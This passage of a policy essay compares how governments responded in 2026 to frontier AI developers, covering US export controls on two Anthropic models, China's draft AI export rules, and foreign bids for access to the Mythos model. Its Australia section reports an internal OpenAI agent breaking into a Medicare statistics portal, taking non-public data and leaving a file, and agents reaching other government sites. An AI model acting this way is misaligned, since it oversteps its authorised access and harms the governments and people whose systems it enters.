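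Both the target and the method were new. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule included a control on model weights, but the Trump administration was not enforcing it. Biden's officials had also generally exempted foreigners inside the United States from controls on emerging technologies. The Commerce Department now claimed that letting someone use a model over the internet was an export. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the directive the first known use of American export controls in this way.

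Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to Mondaq. It could not sort its users by nationality that quickly, so it switched off both models for everybody, including Americans. Its other models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

A second letter from Lutnick eased the controls on 26 June. It let certain trusted partners and their foreign employees use Mythos 5, and it exempted Anthropic's foreign employees too. Anthropic said the government had approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The letter left the controls on Fable 5 in place. On 30 June, after two weeks of negotiation, the department lifted the controls on both models in return for commitments from Anthropic. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, counts 18 days of worldwide shutdown, though some Mythos users waited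 only 14.

### Capability and conduct in June

Capability explains the letter better than it explains the Pentagon's designation. The government left Anthropic's weaker models alone, although they came from the same company, with the same politics and record. An administration that only wanted to hurt Anthropic could have tried to restrict Claude Opus 4.8 as well.

The letter fits the stated concern less well, because it restricted only foreigners, and an American criminal could exploit a weakness in Fable's safeguards as easily as a foreign spy could. Export law covers foreigners, so officials may simply have used the quickest power they had. However, Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites a report that officials had already considered barring foreign employees of American developers from frontier models, and that the industry persuaded them to leave this out of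 the June executive order. Their concern about foreigners therefore seems to have extended beyond the dispute with Anthropic.

The order in which the models returned shows that users' identity mattered too. Officials first approved Mythos 5 for organisations they knew and kept Fable 5 from the general public, although Mythos had fewer safeguards. A government concerned only with capability would have brought Mythos back last. The underlying models presumably did not become weaker before 30 June, so something else must have changed. If Anthropic's commitments made the safeguards harder to get round, they reduced what users could do with Fable, and the government was still responding to capability. If they mainly concerned how Anthropic would deal with officials in future, the government was responding to the company's conduct.

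The administration emphasized Anthropic's conduct. Two days after the letter, a senior official said that Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with the reported weakness had damaged the government's trust and led to the controls, according to Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic said that the weakness was narrow, that the letter gave no details of the security concern, and that it had not received detailed written support for the government's position.

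Both sides had reason to defend their conduct, and the official spoke anonymously after the order had cut off American customers too. The most important evidence is what officials told Anthropic before they sent the letter, and so far only the two parties have described it. If Anthropic dismissed a clear warning, that would explain why Commerce used an order instead of a request. If the warning was as vague as Anthropic says the letter was, 90 minutes' notice is harder to justify, and the earlier quarrel becomes a more plausible reason for the government's impatience.

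Political hostility alone doesn't explain the events of that spring. In April, two months after Trump's attack, Amodei had productive talks at the White House about working together on Mythos. As Anthropic's models improved, the government had become friendlier to it, the opposite of what a balance-of-power theorist would expect between rival states. But a government can share in a domestic developer's strength in a way it can't share in a foreign one's. American agencies could use Mythos to protect their networks, and the danger in June was that other people might use the same abilities against them.

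Anthropic's stated aims are the weakest explanation for the government's letter. Earlier that month, Amodei had called in an open letter for more regulation to stop companies from releasing powerful models unsafely. The government then did roughly that to his own company, though without the published rules and procedures that regulation normally involves.

### OpenAI's case

OpenAI is the natural comparison because it was about to release its own model. On 26 June it announced that it had shown GPT-5.6 to the government in advance and, at the government's request, would first release it to a small group of trusted partners whose names it had shared with officials. Mondaq describes the launch without naming the company, and quotes it as calling the limited release a "short-term step" towards wider release in the coming weeks.

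The government thus asked OpenAI to do something close to what it had ordered Anthropic to do. Politics might explain the difference, since OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms in February and Anthropic had not. But Fable 5 was already on sale when officials learned of the weakness, and a company can delay a launch much more easily than it can withdraw a product. OpenAI had also just seen Anthropic lose two models in one evening, so it had a strong reason to agree to a request. A fairer test of whether politics mattered would be how the government responded to a reported weakness in an OpenAI model that was already public.

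The comparison shows that the government's concern extended beyond Anthropic. In the same month, officials wanted to limit early access to both companies' strongest models, although they were on good terms with only one company. Capability seems to explain why both faced restrictions, while timing, conduct and politics may explain why the methods differed.

### From one company to all of them

The executive order of 2 June on voluntary pre-release review came ten days before the letter to Anthropic, so it wasn't a response to the weakness in Fable. In principle, the order applies to any developer with a sufficiently advanced model, whatever the developer's politics. It gives officials time to find problems before customers start using a model.

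After 12 June the system was less voluntary than it looked. Mondaq describes it as a voluntary framework backed by the threat of immediate export controls. The department had lifted its controls only for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Homeland Security News Wire points out that it could impose controls on a future model from any developer. The letter also conflicted with NSPM-11, the national-security memorandum issued a week earlier, on 5 June. NSPM-11 had told agencies to help AI companies vet their staff, which would let trusted foreigners keep working on advanced models. The letter shut out all of Anthropic's foreign staff, even those who had been vetted.

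The same memorandum prohibits off switches in military AI, making the Pentagon's complaint against Anthropic a rule for all suppliers. A developer could break that rule even if it had no quarrel with the president, while the provision on suppliers' conduct gives officials more room to judge the company itself.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on AI. The Associated Press reported that it provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. No court can enforce it, although Trump called it "morally binding". All six accepted the same terms despite large differences in their politics and relations with the government. The accord doesn't single out the developers with the strongest models, since it includes Nvidia, which is there mainly because it makes chips. Anthropic signed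 four days after the appeals court upheld its designation as a supply-chain risk.

In October the press reported on another framework, which the government had not published. Such a framework is hard to classify because outsiders can't check whether a restriction depends on a model's test results or on officials' opinion of its developer. Secrecy also makes favouritism harder to detect.

Michael was more explicit about conduct. He had become a member of Trump's "super intelligence" task force, and in October he vowed to use export controls and other executive powers against AI companies that don't cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. Under that policy, the government could treat two developers with equally dangerous models differently because one was more cooperative. Capability would still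 matter, but mainly in determining which companies the government could pressure, since an export control on a mediocre model would be a weak threat.

This would also stretch the reasoning behind the June letter. Lutnick had cited the danger that the models might reach foreign military intelligence services. A developer might increase that danger by refusing to share test results or repair a known weakness, but not just by refusing a contract. Whether that reasoning applies therefore largely depends on what Michael means by cooperation. Stan (2026), in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*, quotes him as saying, "You can't give models the control over humans", which sounds like a concern about safety. In the same interview, Michael ruled out Anthropic's return to the Pentagon, about three weeks after the company had signed the accord with Trump.

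## How does China respond to American developers and to its own?

OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in mainland China, so the Chinese government has few American AI products to ban. Its main measures in 2026 applied to companies founded by Chinese engineers. It stopped Meta from buying one of them and proposed licences for exporting the strongest Chinese models. These measures are harder to interpret than the Western bans on DeepSeek, because a government would keep valuable technology at home whether it feared a foreign rival or wanted to protect its own industry.

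### American companies as part of the American state

DeepMind, a London company owned by Google, built the Go program AlphaGo. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) quotes a 2025 study by Xiao, who found that Chinese military researchers "consistently drew connections" between DeepMind's capabilities and American state power. Xiao concluded that they saw private companies' capabilities as an extension of the state's.

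Under Singer's formula, such a researcher would judge capability by the company and intent by Washington, so DeepMind's own aims would hardly matter. But military researchers study American power for a living, and Yarhi-Milo's work suggests that such specialists judge a rival by the weapons they know best. A Chinese trade official might have seen Google mainly as a competitor.

The researchers' view has become easier to defend since then. Patell and Guest note that the Pentagon has made awards to Google, OpenAI and xAI as well as Anthropic. Anthropic later refused the Pentagon's terms, which showed that a company can resist, but within weeks the National Security Agency reportedly began using Anthropic's strongest model. The agency's use of the model would do little to reassure an analyst in Beijing.

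*China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* (Qi, 2026) discusses the two countries' armed forces and names no AI developer. It describes two governments that each fear falling behind and treat the other's new weapons as a reason to spend more. This resembles Jervis's security dilemma, but Qi thinks the situation is worse because "neither side is motivated merely by a desire to preserve the status quo". Qi teaches at Peking University and includes China in this judgement, so he is not only criticising American intentions. If he is right, reassurance would achieve less than it could between two peaceful states.

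In Qi's gravest example, AI might help the stronger side find and destroy the weaker side's nuclear forces before they could retaliate, which he calls both a possibility and a temptation. The weaker side might then feel it had to use its weapons or lose them. Capability helps create intent in this argument, because a government with no plan to disarm its rival might form one once it had the means. An analyst who accepted the argument could not estimate Singer's two factors separately.

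### Fear of Mythos

By July 2026, Chinese officials were deeply worried that Anthropic's Mythos could exploit software flaws and that Washington might use the model against China, according to two sources cited in *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Chinese state media had voiced similar concerns.

This fear rests on both an American company's capability and the American government's presumed intentions. Anthropic said it gave selected organisations early access to Mythos so that they could repair their software, but a Chinese official could see that access as a head start. Repairs to widely used American programs also protect Chinese users, but few of the selected organisations had much reason to look for flaws in software that only Chinese customers use, unless they meant to exploit those flaws.

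Zhou Hongyi, founder of the cybersecurity company 360, said China needed to develop its own Mythos. Waltz would expect this response to a rival's lead, whatever the rival's aims. Zhou also has a commercial interest, because 360 sells security products to Chinese government bodies and companies.

Chinese commentators do sometimes cite Anthropic's stated goals. *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, an October commentary from the Chinese state-media account 玉渊谭天, describes Amodei's entente as a small circle of democracies that would control the AI supply chain and isolate its adversaries. It presents this proposal and the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule as two parts of one American approach. It therefore treats a chief executive's essay almost as government policy, much as Xiao's military researchers treated a company's program as state power.

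The commentary is only weak evidence that Amodei's words influenced Chinese policy, because it was defending China's own export controls and a hostile-sounding plan from an American executive suited that purpose. Amodei published the idea in 2024, but officials were reportedly alarmed by Mythos, which appeared in 2026, so the model's capabilities explain the timing better. His stated aims may still have made Mythos seem more threatening than the same model from another company. OpenAI's 2026 principles name no rival state, so if Chinese officials worried just as much about an OpenAI model with similar abilities, Anthropic's aims probably added little.

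### Why Beijing stopped the sale of Manus

Manus, which makes AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), became famous in spring 2025. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), an article in the Chinese magazine South Wind Window, recounts what followed. Manus moved its head office and core staff to Singapore that summer, and in December Meta announced that it would buy the company for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Within two weeks, several Chinese ministries had begun an investigation. In April 2026, the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to undo it. Manus announced in August that it was independent again.

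China stood to lose Manus's skilled team and the technology it had developed, and other founders might have followed the same route. Fear of losing a frontier model is a poor explanation for China's response, because Manus had built its agent largely on other developers' models, including Anthropic's. 荣 reports that a research institute at Fudan University criticised the move to Singapore as going overseas by "taking a bath", meaning washing off a company's Chinese origins before selling it to an American buyer. The Straits Times reports that Chinese authorities also investigated whether other AI start-ups that had moved abroad had broken export control laws.

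Meta's intentions seem to have mattered little. It planned to use the technology in products such as its AI assistant, a use that poses little military threat. China may still have been less likely to approve an American buyer than a French or Singaporean one, but one blocked sale isn't enough evidence to tell.

The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that China restricted exports of algorithms in 2020, after Donald Trump threatened to ban TikTok unless an American company bought its American business. This is only a partial precedent because TikTok's owner faced pressure to sell, whereas Manus agreed to sell. In 2026 the Chinese government was therefore restraining the founders as much as the foreign buyer.

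### Talks with the developers

Over about a month from early June 2026, officials led by the Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (Zhipu) to discuss restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including some unreleased ones. According to The Straits Times, they considered limits on both open and closed models. They also discussed making it an offence under the national security law to steal or leak AI technology, and restricting who could invest in Chinese AI start-ups. By late July the ministry was also consulting chip companies, according to a Financial Times report described in TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026).

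Chinese legal experts had already discussed similar restrictions in May, before the American letter of 12 June cut foreigners off from Anthropic's two strongest models, so these talks were not necessarily a reply to that letter. The experts proposed a simple filing for basic open-source tools, a security review for more advanced technology, and a requirement that developers keep the most sensitive models unpublished or inside China. A journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary.

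The investigation of Manus began even earlier, before Anthropic announced Mythos, so the case for controls must have started with concern about losing Chinese technology. Fear of Mythos and the American example may have strengthened that case.

### What the draft list covers

On 16 October 2026, the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of banned and restricted technology exports. Twenty-three of them concern AI. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, counts six proposed bans and 17 proposed licence requirements among those 23.

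*How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) says the public could comment until 15 November. The law firm's analysis, published two days later, still called the list a draft, though it relied on documents from October. The ministries had therefore probably not adopted the list by mid-November.

One requirement took effect immediately. Until the final list replaces it, exporters must register transfers of the listed technologies before making them, and must also register any already under way. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) finds no precedent for this in earlier revisions of the catalogue. Registration also applies when a foreigner takes control of a Chinese owner of listed technology, which would cover a sale like that of Manus.

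Under the draft, a company that wanted to export a large AI model would have to check four things.

1. **Training data.** If the company trained the model on China's "core data", it could not export it. If it used "important data", it would usually need a licence. Important data means, roughly, information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety.
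2. **Capability.** Whatever the training data, the company would need a licence to export the model's core technology if the model met any one of three conditions: at least 10²⁶ operations to train it, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place among the world's top ten.
3. **Publication.** The controls would not apply to technology that was already public.
4. **Form of export.** Foreigners could use the model through an app, a website or a programming interface without an export licence. Giving them the weights would count as an export. So would running the model on the company's own servers abroad, though an automatic licence could cover that.

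The Straits Times combines the "important data" and 2-trillion-parameter conditions into one, but Jincheng Tongda & Neal treat them as separate. Their reading makes the draft much broader, because Moonshot's Kimi K3 would fall under the controls for its size, whatever its training data.

The condition on important data does not apply if the data are lawfully public. It also does not apply if they make up no more than 0.1 per cent of the training data, provided that the developer takes safety precautions, the model does not reproduce the data, and the data have not substantially improved the model's ability to develop core technology in the field they come from. If the percentage refers to tokens, the small pieces of text on which developers train models, a training set of 20 trillion tokens could include 20 billion tokens of important data. The developer would still need a licence if the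 model passed one of the capability thresholds.

### Thresholds for Chinese models

The threshold of 10²⁶ operations also appeared in a 2023 American executive order and in the AI Diffusion Rule. As the only criterion, it would not yet have restricted any Chinese developer. ChinaTalk cites estimates from Epoch AI, a research organisation, that the largest Chinese training runs have used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of that.

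Parameter counts catch more Chinese models because many of these models use only a small part of their network for each token. A common rule of thumb puts the cost of training at six operations per token for each parameter in use:

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has, by the company's usual naming, 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active at a time. If Alibaba trained it on 35 trillion tokens (an assumed figure), the training took about 6 × 95 billion × 35 trillion, or 2 × 10²⁵, operations. With every parameter active, the same training would have taken about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, well over the threshold.

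荣 applies the draft to four prominent models.

| Model | Parameters | Threshold it meets | Weights public? | Likely treatment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | Over 2 trillion | Size | Yes | Published version exempt |
| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | Over 2 trillion | Size | Open version | Open version exempt |
| ERNIE 5.0 (Baidu) | Over 2 trillion | Size | No | Licence needed to export its core technology |
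| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | World top ten | Yes | Published version exempt |

A developer could avoid the size threshold by building a model with slightly fewer than 2 trillion parameters, but a good enough model would still reach the top ten. The draft doesn't specify whose rankings count. Possible criteria include overall performance, specialised abilities, safety, training efficiency and worldwide use, so a mediocre but popular model could qualify. A ranking based on use reflects a model's commercial importance more than its danger.

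Agent technology has separate thresholds, such as the ability to coordinate at least 60 agents at once, and would need an export licence if it met them. Companies could not export it at all if it was highly capable and mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government systems.

### The official reasons

The Commerce Ministry says the revision is routine, follows international practice and is not aimed at any country. It warns that criminals or other "non-state actors" could use AI that writes and alters malicious code to attack critical infrastructure, defence industries and core government systems. It wants to keep AI under human control. IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reproduces the ministry's answers to journalists in full.

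That is a fear of capability in almost anyone's hands, and it explains the proposed ban on malicious-code technology well but the thresholds for large models less well. The ministry promises to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced, but a model that can help an attacker can still do so after ten better models appear. Its rank would matter to a government that wanted to preserve a lead.

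The rest of the list also suggests that China wants to protect its industries. It includes 12 solar technologies, among them methods for making polysilicon on production lines with an annual capacity of at least 30,000 tonnes. The ministry cites the use of solar power in defence and spacecraft, but China's strength in the solar industry is at least as good an explanation. Ryan Etzcorn, a consultant quoted by The Straits Times, notes that China has a growing edge in AI, solar power and biotechnology. Beijing may not see national security and the protection of industry as separate motives. In a 2020 speech quoted by ChinaTalk, Xi Jinping said that protecting intellectual property affects national security.

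The lenient treatment of open models is further evidence that misuse is not the main concern. Publishing a model's weights spreads dangerous abilities more widely than selling the weights privately to one foreign company. Yet the ministry proposes to require an ordinary licence for the private sale and only an automatic one for an open-source release, which it says could go ahead almost as soon as the developer files the paperwork.

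Open release helps Chinese models win users abroad, and developers can publish weights while keeping their training data and code secret. This would explain why the ministry favours open release. 玉渊谭天 reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax registered within a week of the announcement and completed their open releases and foreign licensing. Even an automatic licence gives officials advance notice, and they could later make approval less automatic. ChinaTalk points out that developers have an incentive to publish their largest models before the rules are final.

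### Beijing's rules and Washington's

In January 2025, the Commerce Ministry called the American AI Diffusion Rule a "misuse of export controls" and accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. restrictions on AI exports* (2025). The rule covered model weights as well as chips, and twenty-one months later the ministry proposed its own licences for model weights. If accused of inconsistency, the ministry could fairly answer that the American rule also restricted trade between other countries, which was part of its original complaint.

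Chinese officials had studied the American rule in the meantime. A Commerce Ministry website hosts *人工智能扩散框架* (2025), a translation of the rule that 赛迪智库, a Chinese government think tank, made in May 2025 to help "relevant departments". The ministry could easily have found the American threshold there, though this doesn't prove that the ministry copied it.

| | AI Diffusion Rule (January 2025, later repealed) | US letter to Anthropic (June 2026, later lifted) | China's draft (October 2026) |
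| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which models | Closed models above 10²⁶ operations and stronger than the best open model | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Models that meet a data condition or any one capability threshold |
| Which foreigners | Most of those outside a group of trusted countries | All, including those in the United States | All |
| Open models | Exempt | Not covered | Exempt once published; automatic licence for new releases |

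玉渊谭天 contrasts China's objective technical standards with America's habit of sorting countries into friends and enemies. The contrast fairly describes the Diffusion Rule, but it fits the letter to Anthropic less well, since the letter treated a Canadian and a Chinese engineer alike. China's draft likewise distinguishes mainly between China and everyone else. It requires permission for every foreign transfer, so the government can refuse unfriendly countries case by case without listing them.

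The ministry also plans to give some preference to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization. It promises more help with technology exports between members when they need them for training, shared technology or common rules. Members would get this help because of their relationship with China, however capable the model is.

Whether perceived intentions matter will be clearer from the licensing decisions than from the text. If officials let a Malaysian cloud company have a model's weights but refused them to an equally capable American company, capability could not explain the difference. The registration form already has fields for the recipient, the end user and the purpose of the transfer.

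## How do other governments respond to developers they do not control?

Britain, Japan, India and the European Union had no developer in 2026 that could match Anthropic or OpenAI, and none of them treated the United States as an enemy. The two companies were strong and friendly from their point of view, so Waltz would expect these governments to try to offset American strength, while Walt would expect them mostly to accept it.

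Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April 2026 was a harder test for Walt's theory, because a friendly developer had suddenly gained new offensive abilities. The model alarmed several friendly governments, which responded by asking to use it.

### Who asked for Mythos and who received it

Roughly 40 organisations, mostly American, were the first to receive Mythos, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Info.sk's *Anthropic ponúkol EÚ prístup k svojmu obávanému AI modelu Mythos* (2026), a Slovak news report, names AISI, the British government's testing institute, as the only foreign recipient. Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos* reports that AISI had evaluated the model before its release.

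India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, held a meeting that month on the danger to banks and told them to prepare a joint response. By 29 April the government was also negotiating with Washington and Anthropic for "equitable" access for Indian companies, none of which was in Project Glasswing, according to Mint's *India in talks with US for 'equitable' access to Anthropic's Mythos AI*. An unnamed official worried that other companies might release similar models without notice, and said the government needed "to build its capacity as of yesterday". India saw Mythos both as a danger to its power grids, telecoms and banks and as a way to protect them. It seems to have worried less about Anthropic than about others who might soon have a similar model.

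Japan sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model through the US government. Officials from Japan's three largest banks met Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, in Tokyo on 12 May, and the Japanese government also asked the United States to give the banks access, according to Jiji Press in *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model*. Bessent promised access within two weeks, according to Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, as reported in The Straits Times' *Japan government to get access to Anthropic’s latest AI*. On 2 June Anthropic gave access to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including the Japanese government and several Japanese banks. Katayama said her country was "very grateful", as Jiji reported in *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access*.

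Japan asked the American government for the product, and an American minister promised it, even though it belonged to a private company. This was a month before the Commerce Department's letter cut foreigners off from Mythos. Japanese officials evidently already believed that Washington had a say in who could use Anthropic's models. Chinese military researchers had similarly treated DeepMind's abilities as part of American power, but the Japanese drew a friendlier conclusion.

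The European Union negotiated mainly with Anthropic. Officials from the European Commission, the EU's executive, visited San Francisco in late May, and Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access to Mythos. The two sides then argued for months over the type and scope of that access, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), a Bloomberg report. One question was how much access Anthropic would get to European systems in return. By 10 September, ENISA was testing Mythos 5, and BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the agency was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

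| Government | Whom it asked | When access came | Scope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Britain | Anthropic approached as an early tester | Before the April announcement | AISI; reportedly not the later Mythos 5.1 |
| Japan | Washington | 2 June | The government and some banks |
| European Union | Anthropic | By 10 September | ENISA; Mythos 5 but not 5.1 |
| India | Washington and Anthropic | By November | A cybersecurity agency, in small tests |

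The date India gained access to Claude Mythos is uncertain. In early June, Business Standard's *Govt's cybersecurity efforts get Anthropic's Claude Mythos boost* cited unnamed sources who said several Indian agencies already had the model. But S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at India's IT ministry, said in July that the government was still seeking it. The November date comes from The Indian Express' *Centre’s key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model*, which reports that CERT-In, the national computer emergency team, had "recently" received access. Anthropic may have promised access in June and then been unable to provide it because of the American order.

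CERT-In used Mythos on small datasets in controlled environments because it did not want to expose sensitive government data to a model on servers it didn't control. The Indian Express also cites a Financial Times report of 4 June that Anthropic was helping the US National Security Agency use Mythos for "offensive cyber operations" and had placed engineers inside the agency. Officials who had read that report would have had good reason to keep plans of the power grid away from the model. India still kept asking for access, so the government seems to have thought the risk manageable.

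Australia's first response was a government advisory in May, Protective Security Policy Framework's *Cyber Security Readiness in the Frontier AI Era*, which warned of a "vulnerability storm" and told agencies to fix known weaknesses and old systems. According to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*, the advisory also said agencies did "not need access to the most advanced frontier AI models to stay protected". Australia and the other Five Eyes countries gave similar advice to organisations in general on 22 June. The *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026), published by ASD, Australia's signals intelligence agency, warns that assumptions about cyber risk can become outdated in months. This advice responds to capability rather than to a developer's intentions, because a repaired system is safer from any attacker, whatever model the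 attacker uses and whoever built it.

Asking for access to Mythos makes more sense for a government that trusts the model's owner, as Walt would expect, than for one trying to catch up by borrowing American strength, as a defender of Waltz could argue. A model that runs on somebody else's servers adds little to a state's own power if the owner can switch it off. Events in June showed that these governments had trusted the owner a little too much.

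### What changed after the June cut-off

The American order of 12 June led Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but the models' capabilities and Anthropic's stated aims had not changed. Friendly governments had learned only that the United States would cut off its partners without warning, so a change in capability is unlikely to explain any change in their policy.

Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesperson, said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners" and called the episode "a further illustration of why Europe needs to strengthen its technological sovereignty", according to Techzine's *EU investigates control directive of Anthropic AI models*. Antena 3's *După blocarea Mythos, Anthropic a oprit accesul la un nou model AI* reports that Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said access to AI was essential to the debate about national security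 and technological sovereignty.

Much of this predated the cut-off. Regnier was already the Commission's spokesperson for technological sovereignty, and his word "further" suggests that he was adding an example to an existing argument. Europe's exclusion from Mythos in April had also prompted calls for an independent European version, as Info.sk reported on 1 June. am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026) reports that, within two days of the order, Narayan cited the British government's £1.1 billion investment in AI chips. An investment of that size could not have been planned in two days, so the cut-off gave him a new argument for an existing plan.

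In April India had wanted access, and by 25 June it wanted a promise that access would last. During a visit to Washington, Krishnan asked for assurance against "abrupt AI technology cutoffs", as ANI reported in *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026). India was considering using models such as Claude in healthcare and agriculture, where suddenly losing access would do more harm than in a cybersecurity test. The Americans replied that trusted partners would have consistent access.

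The end of the controls on 30 June resolved less for foreigners than for Americans. In return, Anthropic promised to tell US officials about malicious activity, to find and deal with security risks, and to contribute to standards for later models, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. None of these promises would protect a foreign customer from another order. Foreign institutions' access to Mythos remained uncertain for some time. In mid-July, Krishnan was still describing American export restrictions as an obstacle, according to IANS in *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026).

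While India waited, CERT-In was using other models to test software. These reportedly offered 60 to 70 per cent of Mythos's capabilities, but the figure is hard to interpret because a model that completes two-thirds of an attack may achieve nothing.

Chinese open-weight models would be an obvious safeguard, because nobody in Washington can switch off a model that a government has downloaded. No official proposed using them in these reactions. Some of the same governments had already restricted DeepSeek, which would make adopting Chinese models awkward, and China's proposed export licences could eventually reduce the supply. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warned more generally against relying on companies to keep releasing open weights.

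The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports reactions from several European researchers, including Hein. They agreed that the cut-off was a warning but disagreed about how to respond. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich wanted an "Airbus moment", in which European countries would invest jointly in models and chips as they once had in aircraft. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not build anything like Mythos in competition with the United States. He wanted Europe to secure access through contracts linked to datacentre investment, backed by credible trade threats.

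The practical obstacles support Röttger's view, at least for the next few years. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen noted that Mistral, the leading French developer, had "fallen far behind", and that Europe lacked large datacentres and the electricity to run them. German power generation had dropped to its 1985 level. Most European users also had less reason for urgency than the word "shutdown" suggests, because they could still use Anthropic's other models.

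### Australia and the Medicare files

A week after the cut-off, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. Australia's response is the best evidence of how a friendly government reacts to a developer's conduct, rather than to its capability or declared aims.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government released on 23 November. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from a health research institute, it hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. It read parts of the portal's program files and settings, took some non-public data, and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that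 the agent had reached patients' records.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, but OpenAI did not report it to the agency that runs Medicare until 10 September, 29 days later. It sent the report to an email address meant for tip-offs from the public. The agency's staff noticed the email the next afternoon, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and rated the incident "low" in impact. OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay, but the government then took nine days to inform the prime minister's office, which heard on 19 September.

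Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach on 24 September and called it "unacceptable". He said he had expressed "extreme concern" to Sam Altman, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026). Altman declined to attend a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October and sent Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, who began with an apology (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026).

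Kwon told the committee that the breach was "not super-sophisticated" but that the company's response "was not good enough". He said OpenAI had wanted to understand the facts before it told anyone, and had learned to give notice even when its information was incomplete. He agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* adds that OpenAI's agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, and that the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

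Anthropic gave evidence at the same hearing. It had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" without finding a similar breach in Australia, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Both companies said they would welcome a legal duty to report such incidents.

On 10 November, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised a law to regulate AI developers. His government accepted all the recommendations of a review it had ordered after the OpenAI breach, and plans to introduce a bill in 2027. CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that a new regulator would test models, oversee their security throughout development and impose "significant penalties". Officials will also consider making it a crime to fail to prevent an AI system from causing harm. Head Topics' *Australia to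 introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says that OpenAI is unlikely to face any consequences and that the breach broke no current law.

The reporting duty is clearly a response to conduct. The breach was an accident, but people at OpenAI chose to stay silent for four weeks and then to use a public inbox. The wider plan for a regulator is harder to attribute to the breach, because the government was already preparing AI legislation for 2027. The breach probably made the bill stricter and gave it more public support.

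The timing also supports an explanation based on conduct. Mythos had shown in April how well an AI model could attack software, and Australia responded with advice to its own agencies. It announced penalties for developers only after one of them had broken into its systems and been slow to say so. Conduct and capability aren't entirely separate causes, though. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, argued for the new rules by saying that the time between the discovery of a software flaw and its use in an attack had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours. His argument was about what AI can do, and OpenAI's agent had made it easier for voters to understand.

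Australia treated OpenAI more gently than DeepSeek, which it had banned from government devices though DeepSeek had not been involved in a comparable break-in. This suggests that Australia trusts an American developer more than a Chinese one, even after the American one has done something worse. But the comparison is imperfect, because banning ChatGPT from officials' phones would not have stopped an agent that OpenAI was running on its own computers.

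Australia's security agencies had urged the government to let American AI companies train models in Australia, to give the country "access and influence" over leading systems. After the review, Richard Marles, the defence minister, said Australia must engage with frontier developers because AI was "not a technology we can run away from". Because it wanted to work with these companies, the government had good reason to write rules for the whole industry and avoid a lasting quarrel with one of them.

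### Balancing, insurance or access?

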